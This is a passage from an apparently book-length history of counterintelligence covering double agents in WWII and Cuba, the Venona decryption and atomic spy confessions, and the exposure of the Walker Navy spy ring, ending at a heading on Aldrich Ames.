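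MI5 was slow to believe that it controlled all of Germany's agents in Britain, and for much of the war it assumed that others could contradict them. It had some reason to, because the German consul in New Orleans had told one recruit to order late breakfasts at a London hotel, where a contact would approach him. Masterman thought the resulting caution had wasted opportunities for deception.

The Germans' trust in Garbo is harder to explain. Their direction finders had located the Brussels transmitter in under six months, yet they accepted that he could send long messages from wartime Britain without being found. Letting him transmit so much risked making them suspicious, and Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios* treats the committee's willingness to take that risk as a question that historians still have to answer.

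Controlling one rival's sources also gave no protection against another's. Anthony Blunt worked for MI5 during these years and was a Soviet source.

### Cuba's double agents

Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected to the United States in 1987. He said that nearly everyone the CIA had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 had been working for Havana. The Cuban government then published names and pictures of Americans it called CIA officers and broadcast a television series about them. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim* described film of American diplomats in the woods outside Havana, picking up bags, marking benches and leaving electronic equipment, with no sign that they knew anyone was watching. Time reported that some of the double agents appeared in the series.

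Havana had reason to exaggerate its success, and a defector may want to impress his new hosts, but later accounts by CIA veterans support their claims. Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012) reports on a book by a former agency analyst who counted four dozen Cuban double agents over almost three decades. Benjamin Fischer, once the CIA's chief historian, put the total number of false recruits in Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union at nearly 100, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*. These recruits' false reports reached senior American policymakers. Outsiders can't check whether "nearly everyone" is right, because all these counts would miss a genuine source whom neither side had exposed.

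The Cubans could pass the CIA's checks partly because much of what they told the agency about themselves was true. One of them, Rodriguez, told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that he had been on the CIA's payroll for about seven years while working for Cuban counterintelligence. The CIA declined to comment. He often travelled abroad as a businessman, so he would have had a believable reason to go wherever a handler wanted to meet him. A person in his position could accurately describe his job and movements, collect the packages the CIA hid for him, and answer questions with information Havana had approved. Some of the double agents also passed polygraph tests.

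None of these checks required a source to do anything Havana would have forbidden. A double agent could pass them all while his real service watched the handler, photographed the hiding places and examined the equipment.

### Why good reports do not prove loyalty

Services usually test a source by comparing his reports with what they already know, asking him questions they can already answer, and setting him tasks. An accurate report is evidence of loyalty only if a controlled source would have been less likely to send it. Suppose a loyal source is right 90 per cent of the time and a controlled source 80 per cent, because the people controlling him mostly send the truth. One accurate report then multiplies the odds that he is loyal by 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1. Ten accurate reports would multiply the odds by about 3.2 if each counted as separate evidence, but they shouldn't be counted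 that way, because a single decision to send true material could explain all ten.

Information that would badly hurt the other side is a better test of a source's loyalty. Suppose a loyal source would have a 20 per cent chance of obtaining a particular secret, while a rival controlling the source would release it only 2 per cent of the time. Receiving the secret then multiplies the odds that the source is loyal by ten. (These figures are invented, and a real service would have to guess them.) Even this test can mislead if nobody checks the timing. The FBI sent Hamburg accurate convoy details that would have been damaging a few days earlier.

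Handlers also have reasons not to question their own sources. Masterman noticed that an Abwehr officer's prestige, and presumably his income, depended on the sources he had found himself, so the officer would defend them against almost any doubt from Berlin. The Germans hardly ever took the promising recruits MI5 put in their way, yet they trusted worse ones they had found themselves. Masterman saw a milder form of this attachment in British case officers. German handlers could stay attached to a source even when his reports gave them reason for doubt. The Allied committee that approved Frutos's messages refused him so much material that his reports grew long and evasive, and he had to explain why he couldn't describe troops passing through the harbour in plain view. His German handlers still praised him and sent more detailed questions.

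Communist services made the same mistake. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* describes a Dutchman known as M., who worked against the East German Ministry of State Security from the 1960s, first for the Dutch security service and from 1981 for the CIA. A rival's mole can also work among the people who are supposed to detect deception. Heinz Felfe, a Soviet source, was for six years deputy chief of the West German section responsible for countering Soviet espionage. A CIA study of his case describes him as effectively a consultant to the KGB on its operations in West Germany. A CIA source in Polish intelligence provided the lead that exposed him.

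The British could check a source without relying on his behaviour, because they could read what the Germans told one another about his reports. The CIA had no comparable check on its Cuban sources until Aspillaga defected.

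## Venona and the atomic spies: broken messages and a chain of confessions

From 1946, American codebreakers could read some of what Soviet intelligence officers had told Moscow about their sources. The British had done the same with German messages during the war, but nearly everything the Americans read was years old. Historians call the project Venona, its last code word. The messages gave investigators leads on people who had passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, and in 1950 those people began to name one another.

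The messages were telegrams between Moscow and Soviet missions abroad. KGB officers in the United States worked from these missions and sent their important reports by commercial telegraph. (The service had other names in the 1940s, but historians usually call it the KGB for the whole period.) The US Army had collected the telegrams since 1939. On 1 February 1943 Gene Grabeel, until recently a schoolteacher, began sorting them at Arlington Hall, the army's codebreaking centre in Virginia. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a volume from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, reports that the colonel who ordered the work seemed mainly worried that Moscow might make a separate peace with Berlin, and he wasn't looking for spies.

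### Why reusing a pad page breaks the cipher

A Soviet clerk encrypted a message in two steps. First he replaced each word or common phrase with a four-digit number from a codebook. Then he took a page of random digits, called the key, from a booklet and added them to the code numbers one digit at a time without carrying, so 7 plus 5 gave 2. The clerk at the other end had the same page and subtracted the digits. Clerks were supposed to use each page only once, which is why cryptographers call the booklet a one-time pad.

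Nobody can break this system if the digits are random and the clerks never reuse them. Any cipher group could stand for any code number, because some key connects each pair and all keys are equally likely, so a stolen codebook doesn't help an eavesdropper read the messages. Moscow relied on this. Before the end of 1941 a source in Berlin reported that the Germans were studying a Soviet codebook they had got from the Finns, but the KGB did not replace the book until late 1943.

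Reusing a page removes the protection. Suppose 3117 means "meeting" and 6240 means "engineer", and two clerks each encrypt one of these words by adding the same key group, 4852.

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Code group | 3117 | 6240 |
| Key from the pad | 4852 | 4852 |
| Cipher group sent | 7969 | 0092 |

An analyst who has both cipher groups can subtract the second from the first, again digit by digit, adding ten wherever a digit would be negative. This gives 7977, the same result as subtracting 6240 from 3117 in the same way. The subtraction cancels the key because both cipher groups contain it: (*a* + *k*) − (*b* + *k*) = *a* − *b*.

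The analyst doesn't yet know either word. But clerks use some code groups constantly, such as the one for a full stop, so the analyst can guess where they appear. If the analyst guesses that the first group is 3117, the second must be 6240. One such guess could be luck, but a pad page held 60 groups of five digits, so two messages that share a page overlap in many places, and only right guesses keep producing familiar groups. Each right guess also gives the analyst a piece of the key, in this case 4852 (7969 minus 3117). Someone then has to work out from context what 3117 means.

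In early 1942 the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages of key, for reasons the Americans never learned. It bound the duplicates into different pads, often under different page numbers, and separate Soviet offices used them. Because each page existed in only two sets of pads, some people thought there was too little repetition to exploit.

The codebreaker Richard Hallock found the repetition in autumn 1943 in the telegrams of Soviet trade officials, which made up more than half the traffic and mostly concerned American war supplies. In November 1944 Cecil Phillips and his colleagues found a way to match the key in these telegrams with the key in a second set, which they later learned were the KGB's. The trade telegrams had no intelligence value by the time anyone could read them, but the codebreakers needed them to read the KGB's.

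Meredith Gardner, a linguist, reconstructed the KGB's codebook. Late in 1946 he solved the table that clerks used to spell out English names, and on 20 December he read a two-year-old message listing leading scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. Benson (1995), in an internal NSA history, writes that the first and greatest break into the KGB's system did not depend on a captured codebook, though popular accounts often credit one. A captured book helped with an older KGB code, but only from 1953.

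### How much they read, and how late

The codebreakers eventually translated about 3,000 messages, many of them with gaps. NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) gives the shares they could read on some of the main routes:

| Messages | Share read |
|---|---|
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1942 | 1.8% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1943 | 15% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1944 | 49% |
| KGB, Washington to Moscow, 1945 | 1.5% |
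| Naval intelligence, Washington and Moscow, 1943 | about 50% |

These shares depended mostly on how many duplicated pages the clerks had happened to use, and had nothing to do with the messages' importance. The Americans had about an even chance of reading any one message the New York office sent about a source in 1944. They could read only 36 of the messages the Washington office sent in 1945, although many of the KGB's best sources worked in that city.

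Codebreakers read almost all the Venona messages long after they were sent. The first KGB phrase that Gardner read, on 31 July 1946, came from a message of August 1944. He and his colleagues read most of the readable American traffic from 1944 and 1945 between 1947 and 1952, and they did not break the 1942 and 1943 messages until 1953 or later. Work continued until 1980. Although they read some messages to and from Canberra soon after they were sent, Venona rarely gave investigators a chance to stop a leak as it happened, and they used it instead to identify people to question about past leaks.

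### Putting names to cover names

KGB officers used cover names for their sources, cities, government departments and politicians. Some of these names hid very little. The officers called the film producer Boris Morros FROST, which is *moroz* in Russian.

From October 1948, Robert Lamphere of the FBI worked with Gardner on the harder cases. Gardner gave him translations, and Lamphere brought back identifications and facts from FBI investigations that helped Gardner fill gaps in the text. KGB officers had to tell Moscow something about a source's job, movements or family, and each such fact ruled out many other people.

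A message of January 1945, for example, reported that a source called SIMA was moving to the Justice Department's headquarters in Washington. Judith Coplon, a young analyst, had made that move, and Lamphere later wrote that the date established that she was SIMA. The FBI then had to find evidence it could show in court. It sent apparently sensitive papers through her office as bait, and when it arrested her with a Soviet official in March 1949, she had documents in her purse. Hoover, the FBI's director, or possibly someone above him, forbade witnesses to mention the messages, so Lamphere testified that suspicion had come from a reliable "confidential informant" that was not a wiretap. Coplon was the first person the FBI arrested on a Venona lead, but appeal courts overturned both her convictions.

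Travel details could be just as revealing. In June 1943 the KGB wrote that a source codenamed ZVENO ("link") had spent four weeks on an Italian course in Virginia and would leave for Britain by mid-July. William Weisband, a US Army linguist, had spent that June studying a language at Arlington Hall. He shipped out on 17 July and was in London by the 29th. NSA treats the identification of Weisband as ZVENO as settled, but Benson and Warner do not regard it as definite.

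Details about a source's relatives often weren't enough to identify the source without other evidence. A November 1944 message described the wife of a source called LIBERAL as a 29-year-old named Ethel who had been married for five years. Gardner reported this in the summer of 1947. The description fitted Ethel Rosenberg, the wife of a New York engineer, but it was hardly enough to identify one couple in the whole country. The FBI matched LIBERAL to Julius Rosenberg only in June 1950, after his brother-in-law had named him.

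A source called HOMER had given the KGB telegrams between the British Foreign Office and its embassy in Washington. The search for him was slow for a different reason. Russian has no letter for the sound "h", and the KGB's clerks wrote his codename variously as G, GOMER and GOMMER. Analysts did not conclude until March 1951 that these names all referred to one man. By early May the list of suspects had shrunk to Donald Maclean, a British diplomat, who soon fled to the Soviet Union.

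### From Fuchs to Rosenberg

In September 1949 the FBI identified a Manhattan Project source called CHARLES as Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom Britain had sent to work on the bomb in America. One message quoted a scientific paper he had written. By 1949 Fuchs held a senior post at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre.

The British were fairly sure that Fuchs had spied but had no evidence they could use in court. William Skardon, who interrogated him for MI5 from December, could tell him that the service knew he had spied, but not how it knew. Fuchs's father had accepted a post in East Germany, and Fuchs had asked whether this created a security problem, which gave Skardon a harmless reason to start the conversation. For a month Fuchs denied spying, and then he confessed on 24 January 1950. He seems to have hoped that he could stay at Harwell. On 1 March a judge sentenced him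 to 14 years, the maximum for the offence, in a case that rested on his confession.

Fuchs had met his American courier many times without learning his real name, but he could say that the man knew some chemistry. Harry Gold, a chemist in Philadelphia, was already in the FBI's files. Elizabeth Bentley, a former Soviet courier, had named one of Gold's employers in 1945, and Gold gave the FBI an innocent explanation for the connection in 1947. When the FBI questioned him again in May 1950, he claimed that he had never been in the American West. On 22 May agents searched his home and found a map of Santa Fe, where he had met Fuchs, and Gold confessed. He was sentenced to 30 years, the longest prison term the law allowed, though his cooperation may have saved him from a death sentence.

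Lamphere had suspected since February that a source called CALIBRE was an enlisted man at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb. Gold now recalled collecting information from a soldier in Albuquerque in June 1945. His memory and further work on the messages led to David Greenglass, a former army machinist at Los Alamos. Greenglass confessed on 15 June and implicated his sister's husband, Julius Rosenberg.

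Greenglass had more to bargain for than Fuchs or Gold, because his wife, Ruth, had helped to recruit him and he wanted to keep her out of prison. The government never charged her. Greenglass testified against his sister and brother-in-law, received a 15-year sentence, and left prison in 1960.

Gold could name Greenglass only because his handler told him in June 1945 to see both Fuchs and Greenglass on the same trip, which saved sending a second courier. Gold was Fuchs's courier and otherwise had no need to know anyone else at Los Alamos. The merger of two groups in Brussels had similarly given the Germans a path from one group to the other.

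The FBI questioned Rosenberg on 16 June, the day after Greenglass confessed. By the end of the month it had also matched him to LIBERAL, though it could not confront him with the messages. Rosenberg admitted nothing. The FBI followed him for a month and arrested him on 17 July.

The decrypts had started this chain, but the confessions made it usable. An interrogator had to persuade the suspect that denial was pointless, which he could do without proving how he knew something. A suspect who confessed could testify in court to things that officials could not say there, and he usually knew at least one person whom the messages had left unidentified.

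### Where the chain stopped

Julius Rosenberg had more to gain by talking than anyone else in the chain, and the government kept increasing the pressure on him. Hoover wrote in July that proceeding against Ethel might give the government leverage over her husband. The FBI arrested her on 11 August. A jury convicted both in March 1951, and a judge sentenced them to death the following week. Officials let them know almost to the end that cooperation could still save them. They refused, and the government executed them on 19 June 1953.

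Morton Sobell, an engineer who had studied with Rosenberg, also refused to talk. He had taken his family to Mexico in June 1950, and in August Mexican police handed him to the FBI. The main witness against him was Max Elitcher, another college friend. In a July 1944 message, the KGB's New York office had reported Rosenberg's proposal to recruit Elitcher. Elitcher feared prosecution because he had falsely sworn that he was not a communist, but the government did not charge him. Sobell was sentenced to 30 years in prison. He maintained his innocence until 2008, when he was 91 and told a reporter that he had spied.

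Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two engineers in Rosenberg's group, escaped. Barr disappeared from Paris in June 1950, at about the time Greenglass confessed. The FBI questioned Sarant in July but had too little evidence to arrest him, and he crossed into Mexico in August. Both men ended up designing military electronics in the Soviet Union, where investigators could no longer ask them about anyone else.

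Theodore Hall's case is the best test of what Venona could do alone. Hall was a young Harvard physicist at Los Alamos. The KGB used his real name when it reported his recruitment to Moscow in 1944, so the FBI had a much clearer lead to him than to Greenglass. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he did not confess, and no one who had confessed could testify against him. He was never charged. Benson and Warner think this was probably because the government would have had to reveal the codebreaking to make a case. Greenglass understood far less about the bomb, but he served years in prison because Gold remembered meeting him.

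### Elizabeth Bentley's names

Bentley had given the FBI many more names than Gold or Greenglass did. She had collected material from sources in Washington for Jacob Golos, her lover and an American communist who ran the sources for the KGB. After Golos died in 1943, the KGB wanted to put its own officers in direct contact with his sources, which Bentley resented. She was also losing faith in communism. In November 1945 she went to the FBI and gave a statement of about 100 pages. *Cold War Counterintelligence*, an official American history, says she identified more than 30 senior government officials in two networks.

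Bentley brought no documents, and her accusations did not lead directly to any espionage prosecution. The FBI watched the people she had named and tapped telephones, but courts would not accept the wiretaps, and agents never caught anyone handing over secrets. For about a year the FBI hoped to send her back to the KGB as a double agent. Soviet officers had almost certainly guessed that someone was talking, and they took precautions. Prosecutors did convict a few people of other offences, including William Remington, a government economist who went to prison for perjury.

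Greenglass's evidence was much more damaging than Bentley's because he could confess to his own part in a particular meeting, and Gold, who was also there, could describe it too. Most of Bentley's suspects denied everything or refused to answer, so a prosecutor would have had little beyond her word. Each person she named could also see that the others had stayed silent and remained free, which made bargaining harder, because it works best when a suspect thinks somebody else has already talked.

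Bentley's information was still useful. It had put Gold in the FBI's files, and according to NSA the messages confirmed most of what she had said about Soviet espionage. In November 1948, for example, the FBI told Arlington Hall that the cover names ROBERT, DORA and PILOT belonged to Gregory Silvermaster, his wife Helen and their lodger, Ludwig Ullmann. Bentley had already named the two men. The messages are good support for her account, but not completely independent of it, since the FBI presumably used its files on the people she had accused to match some of the cover names.

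### How Moscow learned of Venona

The KGB was first warned about American codebreaking before Arlington Hall could read any KGB messages. In 1944 Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt, apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. The tip was probably too vague to alarm the KGB's cryptographers, but it may have worried their superiors. On 1 May that year, KGB clerks changed how they showed where in the pad a message started. Benson and Warner think the change was cosmetic and meant to please someone senior. The new method left the pad's page numbers unenciphered, which made the Americans' work easier.

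Weisband could tell Moscow far more, because he had joined Arlington Hall's Russian section as a language adviser in 1945 and could go anywhere in it. He was popular there, and Gardner remembered him watching as the list of atomic scientists emerged. From autumn 1949, Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet source, also received translations through his official job in Washington.

Neither man could undo the mistake, because by 1947 Arlington Hall already had virtually all the messages that anyone could ever exploit. The KGB could only warn the people whom the messages might expose. By late September 1949, Philby had learned that the British and Americans believed CHARLES was Fuchs. In October, according to several accounts, Moscow began telling American sources who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee through Mexico. Morris and Lona Cohen, a couple who had worked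 on atomic espionage, got away, but a British court convicted them of spying in 1961, when they were living as Peter and Helen Kroger.

The KGB had to be careful about warning its agents. If everyone in danger had vanished at once, the Americans would have known that someone was telling Moscow about their work and might have looked harder at Philby.

A second chain of confessions exposed Weisband. The messages led the FBI to Amadeo Sabatini, who told it about Jones Orin York, an aircraft worker on the West Coast. In April 1950 York said that his KGB handler in 1941 and 1942 had been Bill Weisband, who had helped him buy a camera for photographing documents. The codebreaking agency suspended Weisband the next month. He always denied spying, and the government never prosecuted him for it, but he spent a year in prison for failing to appear before a grand jury.

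By then Moscow knew the secret, but the American public did not. Benson and Warner found no definite evidence that even President Truman had been told, and he dismissed some of the best-known accusations as politically motivated. They think continued secrecy was reasonable during the Korean War, when officials wanted to keep any advantage in codebreaking. But it left the public to argue about Soviet espionage without the best evidence, and some people concluded that the government was protecting spies while others thought it was inventing them.

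### What a decrypt can prove

The NSA began publishing the messages in 1995. They leave little doubt that Soviet espionage in wartime America was extensive, but they are less conclusive about some individuals. Benson warns at the start of his internal history that a name in the messages is not certain proof that the person worked secretly for Soviet intelligence. Some of the people named were public figures whose loyalty nobody had questioned, and others may have been helping the FBI. A KGB officer who wanted to impress Moscow could also have exaggerated how willing a contact was.

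Gaps in a message could change its apparent meaning. In 1948 Gardner translated part of one message as a description of Rosenberg. In June 1950 his colleagues recovered the 24 code groups at its beginning, which showed that the description was of Sarant, by Rosenberg. The KGB also sometimes gave two people the same cover name. One translation identified BUMBLEBEE as Greenglass until someone corrected it by hand to Walter Lippmann, a newspaper columnist.

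Two messages implicated Ethel Rosenberg, and in one the KGB reported that she knew about her husband's work, which is different from taking part in it. The most damaging testimony at her trial was Greenglass's statement that she had typed up his notes on the bomb. Decades later he said that he could not remember her doing so and had testified as he did to protect his wife. Greenglass was the main witness, and the bargain that extended the case to the Rosenbergs had also given him a reason to say what prosecutors wanted to hear.

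The longest dispute is over Alger Hiss, a senior State Department official. Whittaker Chambers, a former courier for Soviet military intelligence, publicly accused him in 1948 of being a secret communist, and later of spying. It was too late to charge Hiss with espionage, but a jury convicted him of perjury in 1950. The strongest evidence was copied government documents in Chambers's possession, which FBI experts traced to a typewriter Hiss had once owned. Hiss maintained his innocence until he died in 1996.

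In a message of 30 March 1945, the KGB's Washington office reported a conversation with a source codenamed ALES, who had worked for Soviet military intelligence continuously since 1935. The message also appears to say that ALES went to Moscow after the Yalta conference, and Alger Hiss was one of the few Americans who had made that trip. By June 1950 the FBI had decided that ALES was Hiss, and NSA says he "probably" was. Hiss's defenders reply that the wording leaves it unclear who had gone to Moscow, and some have proposed that ALES was Wilder Foote, another official on the trip.

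More evidence came from Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer who took notes from the service's files in the 1990s. The Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014) lets readers compare nine of his notebooks with the Venona messages. The notebooks refer to Hiss by name as a Soviet source, and most historians of the subject now accept that he was one. These historians rely on Chambers's account, the typed documents, the notebooks and the ALES message, which describes someone very like Hiss without naming him.

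## The Walker ring: a report from a former wife

From the late 1960s, the Soviet Union could read US Navy messages because John Walker, a Navy radioman, sold it the encryption keys. The FBI learned about him from his former wife, Barbara, who had known for most of the time he was spying.

The Navy sent orders to its ships by satellite. Anyone within the satellite's range could pick up the signal, so the Navy encrypted more than 90 per cent of its messages. Its cipher machines scrambled text with a set of rotors. The sender and receiver had to start from the same settings, which the Navy distributed in secret key lists. An outsider who understood the machine and had the list could read a message as easily as the ship's crew could.

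Walker took a key list for one of these machines to the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967 or 1968, depending on the account, and sold it for $1,000. Blum's *Spy Ring* (1986) describes how he then left photographs of documents in the woods around Washington and met his handler almost every year in Vienna or Casablanca. The KGB also gave him a device that recorded a machine's rotor settings, according to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022). The FBI's *The Year of the Spy* estimates that he compromised at least one million messages over more than 17 years. The KGB paid him about a million dollars.

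In September 1974 Walker met Jerry Whitworth, another radioman and a close friend, at a San Diego restaurant and asked him for a "blood oath" of secrecy. He then told Whitworth that he sold secrets and that the buyer might be an ally such as Israel. Whitworth began supplying him the following year. Walker later testified that Whitworth's only worry was whether Barbara knew, and that he had assured Whitworth she would not be a problem. But *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (USNI News, 2014) reports that Walker's Soviet handlers had warned him she was the weak link.

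After Walker retired from the Navy in 1976, he needed other people's access to classified material. His brother Arthur took documents from the defence contractor where he worked, and his son Michael stole them from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*. Walker also tried and failed to recruit his daughter Laura, an Army communications specialist.

### The call and the first interview

The Virginian-Pilot (2020) reports that Barbara caught on after her husband moved the family from a tiny trailer into an expensive apartment in Norfolk, Virginia. He admitted that he was spying and let her come along on a few deliveries. They divorced in 1976.

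*Spy Tip Followed Tarot Cards* (LaFraniere and Marcus) reports that in January 1984 Walker's former wife asked a family friend for a tarot reading to help her decide whether to go to the FBI. That August she walked into Walker's detective agency and demanded $10,000, threatening to tell everything if he refused. He told her to think of the children, and she left without the money. She later told reporters that she had waited so long because she wanted to protect her family, her "first priority" (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

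She telephoned the FBI's Boston office on 17 November 1984, according to the FBI's internal messages. *Decade of the Spy*, an official American history, puts her report in 1985, probably because the FBI began to act on it then.

Walter Price of the Boston office interviewed her about two weeks after the call. She drank heavily while they talked, complained about alimony and had no proof. Joseph Wolfinger, an FBI supervisor in Norfolk, later said she obviously wanted to hurt her former husband. Price dismissed the story, and the FBI was ready to close the file. But because Walker lived near Norfolk, the office there received a copy for a routine review at the end of February 1985.

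Wolfinger gave the report to Robert Hunter, who had 18 years' experience. According to Crime Library, Hunter thought Barbara's descriptions of dead drops were uncannily accurate. (A dead drop is a hiding place where one person leaves a package for another, so they don't have to meet.) The Boston office had given most weight to her motive and her drinking, which were good reasons to doubt her. But an angry former wife who invented an accusation would be unlikely to get the KGB's delivery procedures right.

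The FBI then persuaded Barbara and Laura to take polygraph tests, and the examiner found no sign of deception in either. Polygraphs can be wrong, but by then the investigators had two witnesses and a detailed account.

### From the report to the arrests

Beverly Andress, then a new member of the Norfolk squad, and the historian Ray Batvinis explain in *Windflyer* (2015) why the squad could not follow Walker or ask about him locally. He was a private detective, owned a second company that searched for listening devices, and was engaged to a Norfolk police officer. The squad instead studied bank, passport and military records, and in April obtained a court order to tap his telephones, although it had no evidence of recent spying.

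That month Barbara came to Norfolk for ten days to visit another daughter. She told the FBI that Arthur already knew about her call. Andress stayed close to her, partly to keep her calm. Barbara went through with a meeting with John, who hinted that he was still spying and that Michael might be involved. The FBI then learned, to its relief, that neither she nor Arthur had warned John.

The FBI judged that Walker had done too much damage for it to try to turn him into a double agent, and that he would immediately ask for a lawyer if it questioned him. It decided to wait until he drove to Washington and catch him at a dead drop.

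On 16 May 1985 Walker's mother phoned to say that his favourite aunt had died. He told her he could not attend the funeral that weekend, and told his fiancée he had something to do that only he could do. The next day he gave callers different accounts of where he was going.

The FBI began following him on Saturday, when he mowed the lawn and ran errands. Shortly after noon on Sunday, he drove around his neighbourhood to check for followers and then left for the highway. Two FBI men watched from a light aircraft at 3,000 feet while the bureau's cars stayed out of sight. When he turned north towards Washington, the FBI office there sent people to watch the roads.

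*Soviet spy eluded a trap set by FBI at Walker's arrest* (Gertz, 1985) cites court papers showing that Walker drove evasively and that the FBI still lost him from 5 p.m. until 7.45 p.m. That night searchers found his package beside a road in Poolesville, Maryland, with 129 stolen Navy documents inside. The FBI had also seen a Soviet vice consul, Aleksey Tkachenko, in the area, but he didn't collect the package, so the FBI lost the chance to catch a Soviet officer with the documents. Tkachenko left the country four days later. A former intelligence official told Gertz that the Soviets may have overheard the FBI's radios as it searched for Walker.

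Walker found nothing waiting for him and went to a motel in Rockville. At 3.30 a.m. on 20 May, an FBI man pretending to be the desk clerk phoned Walker to say that someone had hit his van. Hunter and a colleague arrested Walker by the lift.

Arthur talked to the FBI for 35 hours over several days. He failed polygraph tests and admitted a little more after each one, and the FBI arrested him nine days after his brother's arrest. Naval investigators found 15 pounds of classified documents near Michael's bunk on the *Nimitz*, and he began to talk as well. Whitworth was the fourth to be arrested. Investigators at Walker's home found reports on the ring that used letters to stand for its members, along with KGB instructions, many marked "Please Destroy".

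Barbara did not know Michael was involved when she called the FBI, and she said later that she would never have revealed the secret if she had. That summer she threatened to withdraw her testimony unless prosecutors dropped the charges against him. Officials said they no longer depended on it because they had the documents and other proof (Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Wife Held Not Crucial to Walker Spy Case*). Walker made a bargain much like David Greenglass's in the atomic case. He accepted a life sentence and testified against Whitworth in return for a lighter sentence for Michael, who received 25 years.

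### Whitworth's anonymous letters

A member of the ring had begun writing to the FBI six months before Barbara called. Between May and August 1984, its San Francisco office received four letters signed "RUS, Somewhere USA". The writer admitted to several years of spying, described a ring that had operated for 20 years, and offered to expose it in return for immunity from prosecution.

The FBI answered through the personal advertisements in the *Los Angeles Times*. In one advertisement, it proposed a meeting in Ensenada, Mexico, and offered to pay for the trip. RUS decided against meeting. In his last letter he wrote that the chance of his past becoming known was "extremely remote, as long as I remain silent". He sent a photocopy to make the letter harder to trace.

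RUS was Whitworth. The Los Angeles Times' *Whitworth Admitted Spying in Letters to FBI, His Lawyer Says* reports that his lawyer admitted this at the end of his trial but argued that Whitworth had thought the secrets were going to Israel. The jury convicted him on 12 counts. The FBI had not connected him with the letters until just before Walker's arrest.

The letters and Barbara's report would have been much more useful together. The letter writer could describe the ring but would not name anyone. Barbara named John and Arthur Walker and told the FBI about a close Navy friend of John's. The letters were postmarked Sacramento, and Whitworth lived nearby in Davis, so an investigator with both reports could have looked for John's Navy friends in that area. But the letters had gone to the FBI's San Francisco office and Barbara's report to its Boston office, which had set it aside.

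### Why people who know stay silent

Relatives and colleagues can notice a spy's money, travel or documents without knowing anything about the intelligence service the spy works for. Barbara could report her former husband even though she couldn't name his handler, so reports like hers still work when that service protects its secrets well.

Colleagues often aren't sure what they have seen. They will usually report a clear breach of security rules but rarely report behaviour with no obvious connection to security. ODNI's *Personnel Security*, a guidance page from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, says people often have to make a judgment call and then hesitate or report nothing. It lists a few serious behaviours that people can recognise with little speculation. Experts interviewed for PERSEREC (2019), a report by the Defense Department's personnel security research centre,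 wanted clearer rules, training with realistic scenarios and better relations between supervisors and security managers. They also thought the department did too little to hold people accountable for failing to report.

The colleagues' hesitation is reasonable because spies are rare. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten spies and one in a hundred innocent people show some warning sign. Among 100,000 employees, about one spy and 1,000 innocent people would show it. A colleague who reported the sign would almost certainly cause trouble for an innocent person.

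Better guidance would not have helped Barbara much, because she already knew what she had seen. She feared what would happen to her children, and she had gone on some of the deliveries herself. Laura also knew what her father had asked of her, and Arthur had strong reason to stay quiet because he was guilty himself.

Investigators can also fail to follow up on a report. The FBI's Boston office nearly closed Barbara's file, and the FBI did not act when Robert Hanssen's brother-in-law, who also worked for the FBI, raised suspicions about Hanssen.

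### Spies who gave themselves away

Some spies tell people who have much less reason to protect them. In the extreme case, Robert Haguewood confided in an off-duty policeman in a bar. Brian Slavens, an 18-year-old Marine who guarded a weapons compound in Alaska, decided to desert while on leave in August 1982. He walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington to sell what he knew about his base, and the Soviets advised him to reconsider. He then told his sister, who told their father, who called naval investigators. Ruder (2025), in *Treasonous Tides*, found no evidence that the FBI had noticed Slavens leaving the embassy, so his family may have caught someone the surveillance missed.

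The Naval Investigative Service described two similar cases in a 1989 booklet, *Espionage*. In June 1985 a witness reported seeing a classified message at the home of Stephen Hawkins, a sailor in Naples. Hawkins said he had taken it home by mistake, but later admitted taking two secret messages with the idea of selling them. In the other case, colleagues became suspicious of Michael Allen, a photocopy clerk at a naval air station in the Philippines, and reported him. He had given away summaries of rebel movements and the Philippine government's plans, partly, he said, to boost his self-esteem.

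### Careless spies and missing ones

Taylor and Snow argue that even spies with some training made foolish mistakes. They give Walker as an example, along with Aldrich Ames, who spent far more than his salary. One could conclude that most spies are caught because they are careless.

Walker's case supports this less well than it seems to. He was careless to keep the KGB's instructions, but investigators found them only after they had arrested him. On the road he was careful enough to lose a large FBI team for nearly three hours. The lead came from Barbara, who had learned of his spying many years earlier. Letting her come on deliveries was reckless, but even a more careful man would have struggled to hide the money and the trips from his wife.

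The data also overrepresent careless spies, since a careful spy whose family stayed silent would not appear in them. In Taylor and Snow's data, 23 per cent of the spies caught between 1945 and 1977 were caught on their first attempt, and from 1978 the share was 38 per cent. Taylor and Snow attribute the rise to better counterintelligence and easier electronic surveillance. Spies caught on their first attempt make up a large part of any list of arrests, though most had little time to do harm.

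Walker himself could easily have been missing from it. Barbara would have kept quiet if she had known about Michael, and a less experienced reader in Norfolk might have closed the file. In either case, anyone studying espionage would have taken Walker and Whitworth for ordinary retired Navy men.

Another reason for caution is that secret information shared by other agencies and allies alerted the Navy to more than half of the spies in Ruder's study of more than 50 naval cases from 1898 to 2010. Some of that information began with a spy's careless telephone call to an embassy, but some came from defectors and sources inside the rival service, whom even a careful spy could not control.

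## Aldrich Ames: unexplained money

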